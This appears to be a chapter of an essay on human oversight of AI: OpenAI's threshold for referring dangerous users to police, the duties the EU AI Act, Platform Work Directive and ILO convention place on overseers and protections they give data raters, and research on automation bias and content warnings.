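OpenAI said it did not call the police because the account did not meet its threshold. Written thresholds protect users from nervous or prejudiced reviewers and make it more likely that users with similar conversations get similar treatment. They also make it easy to stop thinking about a case, because a reviewer who checks only whether the user named a time and a place may not consider whether somebody is likely to die.

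The word "imminent" makes this problem worse. The attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the account, and few people would call a danger eight months away imminent. A reviewer could have predicted both the attack and its timing and still concluded, correctly, that the account did not meet the threshold. In that case, the people who wrote the rule would be mainly at fault.

Employees who pressed for a referral were evidently not using the threshold as an excuse. Bandura's displacement of responsibility would be a more serious charge against the leaders, because they could change the threshold. An executive who says "our criteria weren't met" is citing a rule that the company wrote for itself and later relaxed. The executive might say this to avoid responsibility, or because they had considered the privacy of innocent users and decided that the rule was right. Only a record of the discussion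 could show which, and the lawsuits may eventually produce one.

Self-interest is another possible explanation, since reporting users to the police draws attention to how much of their conversations a company reads. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people overseeing these safety systems are those who profit from them. OpenAI denies that political or public relations concerns influence its referrals.

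The company's position in court is weak evidence about anyone's conscience, because people can deny a legal duty while accepting a moral one. McIntyre reports that in November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all the lawsuits, partly on the ground that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff had compared the company to a psychotherapist, who in California has a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. In April, Altman had written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

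Employees who disagree with a decision not to refer a case need someone else to appeal to. OpenAI could let any reviewer who recommends a referral ask for a second decision from someone outside the original chain of command, such as an independent expert in threat assessment. It could also require the person who rejects a referral to sign a short explanation, since the experiments on accountability suggest that people decide better when they must answer for a particular decision while they can still change it. The second review would add little work if it applied only to cases on which staff disagree.

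## What European law asks of human overseers and data workers

OpenAI wrote its own rules on who reviews a dangerous account and when to call the police. For some other uses of AI, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a person to oversee the system and sets out what that person needs to do the job well. The Act hardly mentions the people who rate a model's answers while a company trains it. Two newer laws on platform work, one European and one international, protect some of these raters as workers.

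### Human oversight under the AI Act

The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. The rules give separate duties to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

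- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would almost certainly not comply if it had a trainee approve every credit score without the power to change any of them.

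The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness, and knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. Skitka's students knew their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question this focus on awareness, since a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause over-reliance.

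Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Cymek's experiment, pairs who expected no individual feedback caught no more failures than one person working alone. The second check would probably be more useful if the deployer recorded each person's verdict and told them it was doing so.

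None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to introduce them in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

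The amendment did not change Articles 14 or 26, but the European Commission must now publish guidelines on Article 26. The guidelines could settle whether "support" includes enough time for each case.

Providers and deployers of any AI system already have a milder duty to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate or use AI on their behalf. Since July 2026 the law has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. The duty probably covers a content reviewer who works with an automatic filter, but may not cover a rater who only labels data.

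### Most raters count as data preparation

Article 10 of the Act, which deals with the quality of data for high-risk systems, lists annotation and labelling among "data-preparation processing operations". Providers must manage these operations properly and ensure that the data is as free of errors as possible. They therefore have a legal reason to worry about careless labels, but Article 10 does not require them to give labellers training, authority or support.

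The Act separates the two roles by when the work happens. An overseer watches a system in use, whereas a rater may have compared two answers about ibuprofen months before anybody used the chatbot. The rater can influence far more answers than an overseer will see, but can't stop or reverse any of them.

Even Article 10 doesn't cover most chatbot raters, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Companies that make general-purpose models have other duties, including documenting the training process. Those with the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing. Red-teamers do this testing, but the companies have no matching duty to look after them.

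Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, such a defence can include legitimate red-teaming to check that a system complies with the ban. This may protect red-teamers from prosecution, but it does not address the distress of the work.

The people who review violent conversations for OpenAI probably aren't overseers under the Act either, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include a company's own filter for dangerous users.

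The AI Act may treat raters as people whom oversight is meant to protect, rather than as overseers. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. From December 2027, a contractor that uses AI to score raters in Europe may have to appoint a competent person to oversee that AI.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers paid work that a digital platform organises with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making. This includes work done entirely online as well as in-person work such as delivery. People hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly.

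Its best-known rule presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls them, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Strict time limits and constant monitoring could help a rater show control. Employees are normally entitled to the minimum wage and sick pay, which would help address low pay and exhaustion, both among the rival explanations for careless work.

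Other rules also protect the self-employed. Suppose a rater in Milan labels images for an American platform that times every task and scores her accuracy. By her first working day, the platform must tell her what it monitors, which factors count most in automated decisions, and what could lead it to suspend her or refuse to pay her. It would presumably have to reveal that it uses gold questions, but not which ones. Only a human may decide to suspend her. If an automated system contributed to the decision, she can get written reasons and ask for a review.

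Many of the raters who spoke to AWU-CWA and TechEquity would have welcomed such information, since few found their employer's requirements completely clear. But the right to an explanation may not cover decisions like those of OpenAI's checkers, who looked for AI use by eye and could not tell raters what had made them suspicious. If no automated system supports such a decision, this part of the Directive doesn't require the platform to explain it.

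Article 12, the rule closest to the complaints of Google's raters, bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their physical or mental health. It applies only to people with an employment relationship, so a rater may first have to establish that she is an employee. "Undue" is vague, and a court would have to decide whether five minutes for two long answers qualifies.

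The Directive bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. This privacy rule prevents a platform from exploiting a worker's distress, but it also seems to rule out software that detects distress in people who label violent material and offers them a break.

The Directive covers only work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. This leaves out the moderators in Nairobi and the American raters who work on Google's and OpenAI's models. The Directive also excludes unpaid red-teamers and reviewers whom a company employs directly without a platform. It is less clear whether it covers outsourcing firms, because some organise and monitor work much as a platform does.

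Many raters in the EU are still waiting for the rules to become national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write them in, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) named three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth seems to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) groups with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

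The delay matters because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country passes its own law to implement it. For now, a rater in Berlin has to rely on existing German and European law. Existing laws can still be enforced against companies. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

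### The first international convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers online work and the self-employed, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026 for digital* lists data work among the jobs the treaty addresses.

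Countries that ratify it must take measures to prevent work-related illness among platform workers. They must also require platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers must be able to get a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and a review if an automated decision withholds their pay or suspends their account.

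Article 5 is the most relevant to people who label violent content. It gives workers the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health", without undue consequences. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that an online worker should therefore not have to keep viewing harmful content without protection. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and platforms may read the article more narrowly.

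The word "imminent" is an obstacle here, as it was in OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, because a labeller may become ill after reading violent passages for months even if no single passage was an imminent danger. The general duty to prevent occupational disease fits such harm better, but each country decides what platforms must do under it.

The digital policy site Bot Populi points out that the treaty does not require platforms to disclose the aims of their automated systems or the kinds of data they use. The treaty also lets countries exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise.

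The Convention binds only the countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, in June 2027 at the earliest. If Kenya ratified it, people there who label data through platforms would gain rights that the European directive can't give them. The Nairobi moderators' lawsuits don't depend on the Convention.

### Distance, volume, anonymity and shared responsibility

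None of these laws sets out to prevent moral disengagement, but some of their rules bear on the conditions that might encourage it.

| Condition | What the law touches | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from consequences | Overseers of high-risk AI must understand the system and be able to interpret its output | Whether raters learn whose model they are training or what becomes of their ratings |
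| Volume of work | The Directive bans undue pressure from automated management of employees, and the Convention requires measures against work-related illness | The number of items in a shift and the minimum time for each |
| Anonymity | Platform workers in the EU get a human contact and a private way to communicate with one another | Whether raters and the people their work affects know anything about each other |
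| Shared responsibility | Deployers must assign oversight to particular people, and two people must separately confirm certain biometric matches | How many raters judge an item and who answers for a bad rating |

European law can help most with the volume of work, at least for European employees. If time limits cause much of the carelessness that Google's raters describe, volume is a sensible place to start, and addressing it doesn't require proof that raters have stopped caring.

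European law does the least to address raters' distance from the effects of their work. A platform must explain to a rater how its software evaluates her, but it need not explain what her ratings are for. She could know how many mistakes will get her suspended without knowing that she is training a medical chatbot.

The rules on intermediaries deal with a different kind of shared responsibility. Google pointed to GlobalLogic, and OpenAI to Sama, as the company responsible for the workers. The Directive requires countries to set up ways of enforcing workers' rights along such chains of contractors, including joint liability where appropriate. That could make it harder for companies to pass on responsibility for working conditions, though not responsibility for a dangerous answer that a rater approved.

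### False reassurance and the convenient culprit

Critics of the AI Act doubt that putting a person in charge of an AI makes it much safer. The psychology magazine In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* argues that people trust an AI system more when a human is involved, even if the human improves nothing. Its example is a hospital where doctors review the decisions of an AI called DocBot. Patients may assume that a doctor can explain or change a decision, and their extra trust is a mistake if the doctor can do neither.

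The magazine supposes that DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right and doctors get 80%. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, DocBot would get 100 wrong. Suppose a doctor corrects half of those but also replaces one in ten of the 900 correct diagnoses with a wrong one. The number of correct diagnoses becomes

$$900 + 50 - 90 = 860$$

The doctor's review has lowered accuracy from 90% to 86%. To raise accuracy, a doctor who corrects half of DocBot's errors must wrongly change fewer than 50 of its 900 correct diagnoses, or about 5.6%. If DocBot were right 99% of the time, the limit would be 5 out of 990, or about 0.5%. Even a doctor who cares a great deal will find it harder to improve on a more accurate system by overruling it.

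A token overseer can also weaken a legal right. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* explains that Article 22 of the EU's data protection law concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might argue that the article doesn't apply because an employee approved the decision, even if the employee simply followed the software. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

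In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can become a scapegoat, absorbing the blame and protecting the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits this description. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against drivers' growing complacency. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

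The driver had a duty to watch the road, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But Uber had assigned one person to monitor, for long and monotonous periods, a car that seldom needed help, and Mackworth had shown in 1948 how quickly attention falls in such work. An organisation that writes "a human is responsible" into its procedures and then creates those conditions has decided in advance who will be blamed when something goes wrong.

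### What would make oversight work

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from poor design. In-Mind recommends first deciding what the overseer should achieve, then providing suitable training and working conditions, and not treating the overseer as the last defence against every remaining risk.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and intentions that fit the role. Exhaustion or boredom can undermine self-control. Article 26 corresponds fairly well to the first three conditions, if "support" includes rest and time. Moral disengagement would undermine the fourth, which the law can't easily require.

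There is evidence that people with power and information can catch an AI's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could also consult other information about the family, but many raters of chatbot answers can't check other sources.

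The drone and physician experiments have similar implications. People felt less responsible when software left them only one option, and physicians did best with a cue at the moment of disagreement. But neither experiment tested a law, and an overseer can have every formal power and still be afraid to use it.

The Platform Work Directive protects human overseers more strongly than the AI Act does. People who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act requires that overseers have authority but does not protect them from punishment for using it. Neither law protects a rater who reports that a model is dangerous, although general whistleblowing laws may.

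### Warning workers before they start

The right to leave harmful work is less useful to workers who learn what a task contains only after opening it. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people in universities and companies who had designed crowdsourced tasks involving sensitive content, and asked how they decided what to disclose.

The designers had no shared standard, and when planning a task they relied on their own assumptions about what would upset people. They described the risks in widely different ways and often learned of harm only through indirect signs after workers had finished. Many also saw a trade-off between warning people and getting good data.

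Qian and colleagues conclude that responsibility for warnings is spread over designers, platforms and institutions, and that it isn't clear who holds it. This resembles Bandura's diffusion of responsibility, except that the people involved were deciding how to treat raters. A designer may worry about workers and still have no guidance on what to tell them, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that these people had excused themselves.

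In a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held separate one-hour sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives. Participants first proposed their own ideas, then criticised sample warnings that ranged from general to detailed. The researchers also showed workers different degrees of choice, from no opt-out to filters that would hide particular subjects, such as cyberbullying.

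The workers wanted clear, specific warnings and to be able to make an informed decision. Some of the designers' interests conflicted with this, since detailed warnings might put people off. The platforms wanted to protect workers without interfering much or losing participants. Eleven workers can't represent everyone who does this work, but an employer could meet much of their request with a few honest sentences in the task description.

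Neither study measured whether warnings made people more careful. The case for disclosure rests mainly on consent, because people can't agree to see something if nobody has told them about it. Even a worker who has been told may not feel free to refuse if they need the money.

The evidence that content warnings protect wellbeing is fairly weak. In 2023 Victoria Bridgland and colleagues pooled experiments on these warnings, mostly with students and other audiences. Warnings made people more anxious beforehand but did not reduce their distress when they saw the material. They also did not noticeably improve comprehension, the measured outcome closest to how carefully someone works. The experiments provide little evidence about workers who use a warning to avoid a task altogether, which may be where warnings help most.

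Warnings could also change the labels by changing who does the work. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters have been harassed online and would label 80% of a set of borderline messages as threats, while the other 70 would label 50% as threats. Overall, 59% of the labels would be "threat". If a warning led half of the first group to skip the task, that share would fall to about 55%. A model trained on these labels would learn to overlook slightly more threats, even though no rater had become less careful.
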